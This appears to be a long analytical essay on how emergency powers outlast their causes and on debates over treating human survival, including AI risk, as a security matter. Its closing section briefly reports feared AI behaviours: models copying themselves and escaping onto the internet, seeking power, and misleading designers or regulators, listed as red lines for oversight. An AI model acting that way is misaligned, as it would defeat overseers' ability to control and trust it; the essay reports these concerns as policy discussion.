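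Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* found a similar division among consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018: emergencies declared over domestic, man-made events were associated with democratic decline, while those declared over natural disasters were not. But a study of nearly 100 democracies, summarised in IGCC's *Climate Disasters Are Putting Democracies to the Test*, found that repeated disasters can erode democracy, particularly in states that respond poorly to public grievances. It attributed this mostly to emergency measures that were hard to reverse. The results may differ because a single disaster is easier to recover from than repeated ones, or because Rydén and colleagues included autocracies, which have more room to improve.

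Selection would produce much of this pattern, since a leader who wants emergency powers can provoke a protest but not an earthquake. A second explanation is that when the declared threat is a group of people, the new powers are meant for use against them, and the government decides who belongs to the group. A natural disaster provides no such group to target. If this explanation is right, an emergency is more dangerous to democracy when it has an enemy, even if the leader who declares it is sincere.

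### Evidence on protection

Governments justify emergency powers by saying they save lives, but the statistical evidence for this is poor. *This time is different?*, by Bjørnskov and Voigt, summarises their earlier study of up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. The study found that the more powers a constitution gives the executive during an emergency, the more people die in natural disasters of a given size. They concluded that governments use the extra powers for their own advantage. This goes further than the evidence allows, because the link did not depend on whether a government had actually declared an emergency, and powers that were never invoked cannot have caused deaths. Countries whose constitutions grant more emergency powers may differ in other ways, such as how well they enforce building codes.

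The same two economists studied 79 countries with Western-style constitutions in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (2020). After a government declared an emergency, repression rose substantially and further attacks became more likely. Here too, the order of events makes the cause unclear, since governments tend to declare emergencies during terrorist campaigns, when more attacks are likely anyway. The finding therefore does not show that emergencies provoke terrorism, but it also does not support the claim that they stop it.

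### The pandemic as a test

Covid-19 offered a better comparison, because almost every government faced the same danger within a few months. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half the world's total, had declared an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that political incentives largely explained which governments did so, and that many used the virus as a pretext to restrict the media. Other governments acted without declaring an emergency. Argentina's president issued about fifty emergency decrees, and India's government imposed a national lockdown by decree without involving parliament. Counting declared emergencies therefore misses some of the most sweeping measures.

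Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues (2021), in *Pandemic backsliding*, assessed governments' actions regardless of their legal form. They scored 144 countries between March and December 2020 on seven kinds of violation of democratic standards, including discriminatory rules, police brutality and emergency measures with no end date. Only 14 had no violations. Ninety seriously restricted the media, 51 set no time limit on their measures, and 29 severely weakened the legislature's ability to hold the executive to account. Autocracies did worse than democracies on average, but some democracies did worse than some autocracies. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2021* (2021) counted nine democracies with major violations and 23 with moderate ones.

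Countries with more violations did not report fewer deaths, so as far as anyone can tell, harassing journalists and shutting parliaments out did not help. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a government that silences reporters can also hide deaths. Edgell and colleagues repeated the analysis with excess mortality, which is harder to falsify, and found much the same result, but those figures existed for only 63 of their countries and for none in sub-Saharan Africa. People have also overinterpreted the result. It cannot show that lockdowns failed, because the index does not count lockdowns or school closures as violations unless they were indefinite, disproportionate, discriminatory or brutally enforced. Edgell and colleagues also cite a study by Ruth Carlitz in which stricter limits on movement reduced infections in Africa.

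Governments did give up many of the powers. International IDEA's *Pandemic states of emergency* (2022) counted as many as 93 emergencies in force in March 2020 and an average of 51 after July, even though later waves of infection were much larger. Authoritarian regimes and the strongest democracies declared fewer emergencies than the countries in between, probably because authoritarian regimes did not need permission to act and strong democracies could manage without emergency powers. V-Dem data reported in *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* show 83 states with no violations or only minor ones in the second quarter of 2021, up from 48 a year earlier. Courts and parliaments were part of the reason, although some courts also forced governments to withdraw useful quarantine and testing rules. The fall in the number of emergencies is less encouraging than it looks, because governments had often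 renewed the remaining ones repeatedly.

New Zealand's response to Covid-19 is the best example for those who defend emergency powers. The government declared a national emergency on 25 March 2020 and ended it on 13 May. By law, the emergency lapsed after seven days unless a minister renewed it. Meanwhile, the leader of the opposition chaired the parliamentary committee that questioned ministers. About 25 people died of the virus that year in a country of five million. Being an island state helped a great deal, and the last controls continued until August 2023 under a law that Parliament had rushed through in two days. But the emergency protected people, bound ministers as well as the public, and left nobody with a lasting hold on power.

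In August 2020 New Zealand's High Court ruled that the order to stay at home, though justified, had no legal basis for its first nine days. New Zealand was not unusual. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) had classed 115 of 853 emergency declarations as unlawful and found that autocracies were the more frequent offenders. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found the opposite pattern during the pandemic, with a better rule of law associated with a higher risk of unlawful behaviour. A plausible reason is that democracies place more legal limits on governments and have more judges willing to rule that those limits have been breached. An unlawful emergency may therefore be a poor sign of entrenchment, at least where a court can identify the breach and the government obeys the ruling.

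In Hungary, by contrast, parliament voted on 30 March 2020 to let the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, rule by decree indefinitely. It repealed that law in June, but the government declared a new emergency in November. In May 2022, as that emergency was running out, the government declared another over the war in Ukraine. This is the second of Hansen's four endings, in which one threat replaces another and the emergency powers remain.

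### How powers outlast their cause

A vague trigger makes it hard to say when an emergency is over. Ní Aoláin (2018), the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, described the new emergency practices that governments adopted after September 2001. Human rights law accepts war as a ground for declaring an emergency. According to Charity & Security Network, she suggested that talk of a global war on terror had made the legal basis for emergency powers less clear. An ordinary war usually ends in a surrender or a treaty, but terrorism has no equivalent endpoint.

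Emergency powers most often last because they are renewed by default, which the United States has been trying to prevent since 1976. That year, after finding that four national emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933, Congress passed the National Emergencies Act. Under the act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it with a short notice. Congress also meant to be able to end an emergency without the president's agreement, but since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling it has needed enough votes to override a veto. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. George W. Bush declared one in August 2001 because the law on export controls had expired, and his successors kept renewing it as a substitute for legislation. By 2022 about forty emergencies were in force, most of them supporting economic sanctions.

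Most sanctions do little harm to American democracy, so the number of emergencies alone is not alarming. But presidents can also use the same procedure for other purposes. In February 2019 Donald Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border to fund a wall after Congress refused to provide the amount he wanted. Congress voted twice that year to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed both resolutions, and it lasted until Joe Biden took office in 2021.

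Surveillance law had stronger expiry dates. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Section 215, which let investigators demand business records, was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress extended it several times. In June 2013 the public learned from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor, that a secret court had interpreted the section to let the National Security Agency collect records of almost every American's phone calls. A federal oversight board reported in 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, and Section 215 lapsed in March 2020 because the two houses could not agree on another extension.

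The expiry date eventually worked, but more than fourteen years late. It forced Congress to keep voting on the power, but voters could not know until 2013 how that power had changed.

Other parts of the Patriot Act had no expiry date and were used against new targets. One section allowed "delayed notice" searches, in which agents search a home and tell the owner later. Federal courts reported more than 11,000 requests for such warrants in 2013. Most were for drug cases, and about fifty concerned terrorism. Denmark's "terror packages" followed a similar pattern. They gave the intelligence services more access to personal information and phone data. According to Djøf, a Danish professional association, these powers now affect law-abiding citizens and have come to seem normal.

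New agencies employ permanent staff to deal with a threat. The Department of Homeland Security, which combined 22 existing bodies in 2003, has always had reasons to continue, and in the summer of 2020 it sent officers to confront protesters in Portland, Oregon. Even honest staff have reason not to declare a threat over, because they see evidence of danger every day and would take the blame if an attack followed. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* argues, tentatively, that terrorism harms democracy mostly by speeding up the growth of the state and corroding politics. If so, studies that count declared emergencies miss much of the effect, as the Paris School would expect.

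### The stomp reflex

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that governments also overreact to disasters because elites wrongly expect people to panic and so impose top-down control. In *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021), he notes that 32 countries used soldiers or military equipment to enforce pandemic rules, sometimes with casualties. Disaster sociologists have found since the 1950s that mass panic is rare and that survivors usually help one another. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, exaggerated reports of violence led the mayor of New Orleans to move police from rescue work to stopping looters, and a few days later police shot and killed two unarmed people on a bridge.

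The stomp reflex explains Katrina well, since the officials involved gained nothing from their response, but it explains the pandemic less well. If fear of disorder had driven governments, they should have acted similarly whatever powers their constitutions offered, but Bjørnskov and Voigt found that political incentives mattered. Fear of panic can also lead to too little action. Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in March 2020 that he was playing the virus down because he did not want to create a panic. Polls that spring also showed large majorities in favour of lockdowns in many democracies, so much of the control was not simply imposed from above. The stomp reflex is probably real but only one of several causes. The cause matters because better knowledge of how crowds behave might correct leaders' mistaken fears but would not restrain leaders who want more power.

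### American states limit their governors

Several American states restricted emergency powers after governors used them against Covid-19. In Michigan, Governor Gretchen Whitmer declared an emergency in March 2020 and continued it after the legislature refused to approve an extension at the end of April. She relied on a 1945 law that set no time limit. The state's supreme court struck down the law in October. Within days, her health department reissued many of the same rules under a public health statute.

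Pennsylvania's governor, Tom Wolf, could renew an emergency declaration every 90 days. Legislators voted in June 2020 to end the COVID-19 emergency, but the state supreme court held that he could veto their decision. That September a federal judge called his regulations "shockingly arbitrary", as Reason's *Why Didn't COVID-19 Kill the Constitution?* recounts. In May 2021 voters amended the constitution so that a declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. The new limit also applied to the opioid epidemic, which Wolf had declared a disaster in January 2018 under a declaration he had kept renewing. The legislature let that declaration lapse in August 2021.

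Legislatures in Kentucky, Ohio and elsewhere passed their own limits on emergency powers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants states to set such limits before any AI emergency, calls these reforms "reactive and unnecessarily partisan". They were reactive. The charge of partisanship is true of Michigan and Pennsylvania, where Republican legislatures opposed Democratic governors, but in Ohio a Republican legislature overrode a Republican governor's veto.

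Stricter rules on declaring an emergency also seem to work unevenly. In a separate study, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments declare more emergencies over natural disasters where the rules make it easy, but found no such effect for emergencies over political turmoil. Procedural limits may therefore restrain governors and presidents least in the emergencies that harm democracy most. Peltz found abuse less likely where the high court was independent and the opposition could investigate the government, and both conditions have to exist before the emergency begins.

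## The case for treating human survival as a security matter, 2019–2023

Courts and opposition parties can restrain the use of emergency powers only if they exist before the emergency begins. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom argued that the powers themselves may also have to exist beforehand, because some future invention could leave governments only days to respond. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, had helped found the study of existential risk in the early 2000s. In 2020 Nathan Sears proposed that governments make human survival an aim of security policy in its own right. Hobson and Corry, replying to Sears, asked whether this would bring collective protection or serve hegemonic interests. They took Bostrom's paper as a warning of where such thinking could lead.

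### The urn and the black ball

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck. A ball cannot be put back once it is drawn, because a technology cannot be uninvented.

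Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government that learned of this could ban nuclear physics, but students and foreign scientists would work out the secret. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. He thinks it plausible that more than one in a million people, or over 7,000 worldwide, would destroy a city whatever the punishment.

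The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make even the most widely condemned crimes virtually impossible.
- Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
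- People and states have many different motives. Most are at least partly self-interested, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he thinks a disaster of this size would already outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

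| Type | How the damage happens | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | Global governance |
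| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance, with more policing where the damage is hard to see |
| 0 | A discovery causes disaster by accident, although everyone took normal care | A physics experiment that converts the planet into "strange matter" | More caution, if those who come later are cautious too |

AI appears mainly under Type 2a. Bostrom describes a race to build superintelligent machines in which the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone who takes greater risks.

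He then considers four responses and rejects two of them as general solutions. Stopping technology altogether would require ending inventive activity almost everywhere, which he considers unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. Changing people's motives would not help much against easily made weapons. Halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce that risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because in most scenarios those who remained could still cause the destruction. The other two responses are preventive policing and global governance.

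Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what extreme policing might look like. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software looks for suspicious activity, and human officers can question the wearer or send a drone. At about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Every country would have to take part, since one malicious person anywhere might be enough to cause a catastrophe. He compares a state that refused for the sake of its citizens' privacy to a failed state that shelters terrorists.

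### What Bostrom recommends and what he only infers

Bostrom suggests starting with modest measures, such as background checks for staff in some biology laboratories, a stronger Biological Weapons Convention, and a few closely supervised companies that would make DNA to order, so that nobody else could buy a synthesis machine. He also wants researchers and funders to slow the most dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a strategy he calls differential technological development.

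He argues that if the hypothesis is true, only mass surveillance and global governance together would give civilisation a general ability to survive whatever comes out of the urn. This is a *pro tanto* reason for them, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He does not say whether the world should build either.

The argument for the panopticon holds only if the goal is general protection, against every possible black ball, including those nobody has thought of. A government that wanted protection only from dangers it could identify might stop at laboratory checks. Even if the goal is general protection, the two remedies may work against each other. Bostrom admits that tighter control at home could make war between states worse, since the bloodiest wars have relied on efficient taxation, conscription and propaganda.

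Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, doubt that Bostrom's paper is only a thought experiment. It appeared in a policy journal and listed worldwide surveillance among its policy implications, and Bostrom presented the idea in a TED talk that had more than 2.5 million views. A 2021 magazine version urged readers with influence over policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes in those areas might be the only way to stabilise civilisation. The text does support reading the paper as a thought experiment, because Bostrom makes the need for surveillance conditional on a particular kind of invention. But the paper contains everything a securitising move requires except the demand itself, and a politician could easily repeat the threat and the remedy without the condition.

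### Existential security

Sears (2020), in an article also titled *Existential security*, openly called for treating human survival as a security matter. The article was concerned with human-made dangers that could cause the collapse of civilisation or the extinction of the species. Sears argued that security always means protecting something from threats to its survival, whatever that something is. Governments could therefore apply the same logic to humanity.

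Sears found both existing frameworks inadequate. National security protects one state, usually from other states, and he thought that applying it to existential threats could make them worse. Governments built nuclear arsenals to protect their nations, for example, and those arsenals now endanger everyone. Human security, as the tribute *Nathan Sears* describes it, is about individual citizens. It usually covers poverty, disease and violence, and a government could do well on all three while the species remained exposed to a single catastrophe.

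Sears instead proposed a framework in which the referent object is humankind and the core value is its survival. The means are mutual restraint and resilience, supported by a wide range of capabilities beyond the military. The main actors, states and global political institutions, should plan across generations.

Mutual restraint is milder than Bostrom's panopticon because it mostly affects governments with dangerous capabilities, while the panopticon would monitor everybody. But the framework relies on states to restrain themselves, and Sears did not convincingly explain why they would. In his later historical research, he found that great powers tend to put the nation first.

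Sears died in a fire in Montreal in March 2023, a few months before Hobson and Corry's reply appeared, so others have answered it.

### The reply as an argument

Hobson and Corry wrote a short commentary, and their reasons are scattered through it. Put in order, they amount to four premises and a conclusion:

1. "Humanity" groups together people who are very unequally exposed to danger and very unequally responsible for it.
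2. Risks are lasting conditions. If governments treat them as threats, emergency measures will spread and have no natural end.
3. The practice of security grew up around the sovereign state, so using it to protect the planet brings the state's habits along, including its division of people into "us" and "them".
4. Whoever decides what humanity is and how to protect it gains power. In a world of unequal states, this will tend to be someone who is already powerful.

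Existential security may therefore become the work of a "global security elite" that operates within existing hierarchies and extends them. Each premise combines a near-definition with a claim about what governments will do, and that claim needs evidence.

### Does "humanity" hide inequality?

A total doesn't show how its parts differ, so the premise about humanity is true in that sense. How much this matters depends on the danger. Extinction would kill everyone, although the burden of preventing it would fall more heavily on some people than on others. Lesser disasters can affect people very unequally. Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent would be met if two-thirds of the people of South Asia died and nobody elsewhere did.

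The categories also affect what gets attention. *Endgame Philosophy* points out that in Bostrom's early classification genocide is a local risk, and so not an existential one, even when it wipes out a whole people. Hobson and Corry add that those who spoke for humanity in the past often left out people they called savages, and that much violence was committed in humanity's name.

But people who appeal to humanity can also be frank about inequality. The 1992 UN climate treaty calls climate change a common concern of humankind and asks developed countries to take the lead. In another paper, Sears himself judged that only China, Russia and the United States had the means to threaten everyone, and he discussed their greater responsibility. The objection is a good reason to ask anyone who proposes to protect humanity who is exposed, who is causing the danger and who will pay, but it is a weaker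 reason to stop using the word "humanity".

### Does the emergency become permanent?

If a danger is always possible, an emergency that lasts as long as the danger will never end. Bostrom accepts something close to this, since he thinks the world could stay vulnerable for good if no protective technology is possible. Whether a lasting danger calls for emergency measures at all is an empirical question. Aviation regulators have managed a lasting danger for decades without suspending anyone's rights, and supervising DNA synthesis would be much more like aviation safety than like the panopticon.

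The record since 2001 partly supports Hobson and Corry. Many emergency powers outlasted their cause, and democracy suffered most in emergencies that had a human enemy. Existential security is supposed to avoid a human enemy by treating the technology as the threat. But when weapons are easy to make, unknown individuals who could be anywhere become the enemy. Officials would have to decide whom to suspect, and Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

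### Does security bring the state with it?

Hobson and Corry base this premise on history. They reject Sears's view that the logic of security is the same in every setting, and argue that it took its present form from about 1940, when governments, above all the American one, replaced the language of war with that of "national security". But a practice that developed historically can also change. They partly concede this by saying that it changes slowly, and they ask whether national security is obsolete for these dangers "or do we only wish it to be so".

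There is little evidence to settle the question. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find that every attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons or climate change has failed, so nobody has seen what success would do to the state in the two largest cases. The ozone treaty produced no global security elite, but it may not be a fair test, since governments reached it mostly through ordinary diplomacy.

The best support for the premise comes from Lewis-Jones, who defends existential security and applies it to nuclear weapons. Lewis-Jones thinks the framework will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national security. If so, the state remains the judge of what humanity's survival requires.

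### Who gains by speaking for humanity?

Hobson and Corry take the idea that defining a danger brings power from Carl Schmitt, the German legal theorist who held that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception, when normal rules stop applying. Making that decision is certainly a form of power, but the people who define the danger do not always get to make it. Power seems to go mainly to those who administer the response. In the 1940s, for example, General Groves gained far more power than the scientists who warned about the atomic bomb.

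Bostrom gives the clearest example of the hegemonic outcome. He writes that his hypothesis would be satisfied if one superpower became so dominant that it could impose a protective scheme on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency. He describes this possibility without endorsing it, but a government that wanted such dominance could use his argument unchanged.

Cremer and Kemp both worked in the field they criticised, Cremer at the same Oxford institute as Bostrom. They examined who was already speaking for humanity, and found that the field's main centres were in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area and that much of its money came from a few technology fortunes. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of that work concerned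 existential risks. The field had also gained the attention of governments and the UN. Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, had cited the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, and a report by the UN secretary-general had taken up the idea of existential risk.

Cremer and Kemp's deeper objection is to the values in Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe. The definition includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. A billion years of peaceful and equal life without much new technology would therefore be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction by nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree.

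This criticism affects only part of the case for preventive policing. People don't need unusual ethical views to fear the death of 15 per cent of humanity. Bostrom's values matter when he rejects the alternative, a complete halt to technological development, because he considers permanent stagnation an existential catastrophe. Someone who does not share that view might choose a halt over worldwide surveillance, and would then have to answer only his other objection, that a halt is unrealistic.

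Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unrepresentative view may still be correct, and a danger can be real even if a billionaire donates money to address it. In 2021 these researchers could advise governments but not give orders, so their influence was still some way short of entrenchment. The large technology companies, armed forces and powerful states that would carry out the advice are more worrying, because they create most of the new dangers and run most of the surveillance. Cremer and Kemp (2024) put this more bluntly when they republished *Democratising Risk* as a book chapter, writing that the field's dominant approach aligned with the interests of elites who contribute to existential risk. Powers granted to protect humanity could therefore strengthen those who endanger it.

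### Must it entrench, or only may it?

The critique shows that treating human survival as a security matter may entrench power, and Hobson and Corry claim no more than that, since they ask a question and describe a danger. Showing that it always entrenches power would require evidence that whenever a threat is successfully treated as a security matter, a few people gain powers that nobody can later take away. New Zealand's pandemic emergency is a counterexample, at least within one country.

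New Zealand's example is not very reassuring for the world as a whole, because its opposition and courts could check its ministers, while the world has no opposition and no court that great powers reliably obey. Bostrom is even blunter about this than his critics, writing that if a sufficiently harmful ideology captured a world government it could be "game over for political progress", because the government might never allow an experiment that revealed a better way to live. By his own definition, a permanent global tyranny could be an existential catastrophe. Anyone who accepts that definition has to weigh one existential risk against another, and cannot treat the loss of freedom as a minor sacrifice for survival.

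### What the critics offer if the danger is real

Hobson and Corry offer little guidance to a minister who has just learned of an urgent danger. They end with questions for scholars and a hope that security might one day serve all lives. Kivimäki (2025), in *Is Securitisation a Natural and Useful Response to Existential Threats?*, objects that people too often assume there is no positive alternative to securitising such threats, and proposes one he calls "peacification".

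Cremer and Kemp are more practical. They want governments to consider banning or pausing dangerous technologies, and they ask why Bostrom and Ord dismiss this so quickly. They cite the 1976 convention that banned hostile weather modification after the United States had tried it in Vietnam. The treaty seems to have curtailed further research. They also want citizens' assemblies to examine proposals before governments adopt them. They argue that diverse groups judge better than uniform ones, and that the public is often more cautious than its government about catastrophic risks.

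A ban has one great advantage over the panopticon: stopping a few developers makes it unnecessary to watch everyone else. But the ban on weather modification covered something of doubtful military value, whereas a ban on something states badly want needs enforcement, which again raises the question of who would enforce it. Assemblies also take months, and voters can be frightened into demanding harsh measures as readily as ministers can. Cremer and Kemp's approach suits a danger that develops over several years in the hands of a few organisations, which is roughly how the most capable AI has developed. It would be useless against a plague recipe already posted online, although an assembly could decide beforehand what officials may do in such a case and when their powers lapse.

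In *When is securitization morally required*, Rita Floyd treats security measures as permissible when they look like the best option, and obligatory only after plausible and less harmful alternatives have failed. This works reasonably well for slow dangers, where failed negotiations would meet that condition, but with a fast danger there may be no time to try alternatives first.

### The defenders' answers

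Defenders reply that refusing to speak of humanity's security leaves the debate to people who speak of national security. Deogin argues that framing AI as a national security issue turns the pursuit of safety into one of supremacy, and rules out options such as a moratorium or a single international project. Treating AI as a threat to everyone would probably be safer in the long run than either a national approach or ordinary politics, if it succeeded.

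Lewis-Jones similarly argues that nuclear deterrence already gambles with everyone's survival, and that a few governments decided to take the gamble. He cites a series of Taiwan war games in which three of fifteen rounds ended in a strategic nuclear exchange. The conference paper *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival* (2025) accordingly treats deterrence itself as a securitising move. Cremer and Kemp were arguing for something else, but they supply further evidence for this reply with an example of power already entrenched by appeals to the nation's survival. They note that fear of sudden war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack, an arrangement that the scholar Elaine Scarry calls a "thermonuclear monarchy".

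This is a good answer to anyone who would reject existential security and then do nothing. But it does not show that existential security would remove the people now in charge, and Lewis-Jones expects it to need their support. The conference paper also concedes that existential security would have "its own securitisation risk". Deogin accepts that technical standards, tests of AI systems and many legal duties need no security claim, so there are options besides appealing to humanity's security or the nation's.

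Bostrom instead argues that a reliable surveillance system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. He suggests that states could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Several independent parties would have to consent before anyone used it, and officials would see only the information they needed. He accepts that the system could make tyranny more likely, but thinks a careful project begun in calm times might also prevent a worse one begun in a panic.

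Experience supports writing the limits on emergency powers in advance. Officials found the hastily written Patriot Act easy to interpret broadly, whereas New Zealand's time limit on emergencies was already law when the pandemic began, and it worked. Building the surveillance in advance is much riskier, because a later government that wanted to misuse it would only have to get round the safeguards.

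## Extinction warnings from scientists and AI companies, 2023–2024

Until 2023, the argument about treating human survival as a security matter took place mostly in journals and at a few research centres. It reached a mass audience that spring, soon after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and then a stronger model, GPT-4. Scientists and company heads warned the public and the US Senate about the danger of AI, and later warned governments preparing for the first international AI summit. They agreed far more about the danger than about how to respond to it.

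### Three appeals in ten weeks

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release. Its 31,810 signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. They also asked whether people should build minds that might eventually outnumber and replace them, and said such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

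Of the three appeals, this one came closest to a textbook securitising move, since it warned of a threat to everyone and demanded a step governments almost never take, halting a legal line of research at short notice. It failed, as no leading laboratory announced a pause and no government imposed one.

On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate subcommittee. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he wanted a new agency to license models above some level of capability and to withdraw the licence from developers who broke the rules. He also wanted outside audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. He suggested that the threshold for a licence could be the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents. He rejected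 the pause, arguing that safety standards mattered more than how long development stopped. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who also testified, saw no need for a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

The senators did not fully grasp the claim about extinction. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman responded with his views on employment. Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor who had signed the pause letter ("spiritually, not literally", he told the senators), pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said his worst fear was that "we cause significant harm to the world", according to Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called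 for Congress to regulate AI*.

The third appeal, published on 30 May, was a single sentence of 22 words. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center, an American non-profit, wanted to show how many experts shared the worry. A forum post announcing the text, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of moving the idea into the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public treats as respectable. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, but Meta's executives did not.

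None of those three company heads had signed the pause letter. They could sign the May statement because it committed them to nothing. The extinction claim therefore gained its most powerful supporters only once it no longer came with a demand, which a securitising move also requires.

### Scientists from China and the West

The most specific demands came from academics. In October 2023, researchers from several countries met near Oxford for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), convened by Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Nineteen people signed the resulting statement, none of them from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) records that the signatories wanted governments to register every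 model above a certain capability, including open-source copies, which anyone can download and alter. They also wanted governments to monitor large data centres and immediately shut down any system that crossed agreed red lines, and they wanted developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety.

At a second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants wrote down the red lines. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

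- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability to do any of these things.

To keep their access to world markets, countries would need domestic rules that met a global standard. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (September 2024), from a third meeting, held in Venice, asked states to keep safety research separate from their rivalry over AI and to draw up joint plans for emergencies.

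These proposals are collective because they would bind the strongest developers everywhere, including those in the signatories' own countries. But they rely on national governments to carry out the registration and shutdowns. That could matter because a government can write AI safety rules that also target its critics. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) gathered public statements about extreme risks from both countries and found experts in each who worried about AI that improves itself explosively or escapes human control. Because they searched for such statements, their collection cannot show how common the worry is. One of their Chinese sources is a security standard for generative AI, which tells companies to watch for models that can deceive people or replicate themselves. The same standard requires companies to suspend users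 who repeatedly enter "illegal, unhealthy information", and it lists content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system among the main risks.

The signatories in Beijing saw an encouraging precedent in the Cold War, when cooperation among scientists and governments helped avert nuclear catastrophe. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made the same comparison in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. The comparison is selective, since the plans of 1946 failed and the superpowers limited their arsenals only after building thousands of weapons.

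IDAIS has since turned to the misuse of AI, a danger that governments may find easier to act on. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the fifth meeting concentrated on cyberattacks and biological misuse, and that participants expected people with little technical skill to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. Loss of control appears only as one of the further challenges ahead. Rival states share criminals and terrorists as enemies, so the new emphasis may win more cooperation, but it also means that the threat is once again a human enemy.

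### How American texts describe the danger

Researchers can count how often people speak of AI as a threat or as a risk. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 25 American texts: government documents, statements by scientific organisations and independent experts, and articles from CNN and *The New York Times*. They labelled the texts with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "militarisation", and counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together. Some codes came from securitisation theory, and they added others after a first reading.

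"Security" appeared 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135 times and "threat" 383 times. "Regulation" appeared with "catastrophic" 19 times and with "adversary" once, while "militarisation" appeared with "adversary" 18 times and never with "catastrophic". Americans seem to have had two discussions about AI, one about preventing disasters through regulation and the other about beating an adversary.

The two researchers illustrate the split with the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 and a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up to advise the president and Congress.

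| Share of all codings in the document | Biden's order (2023) | National Security Commission on AI (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |
| Militarisation | 1.60% | 10.67% |

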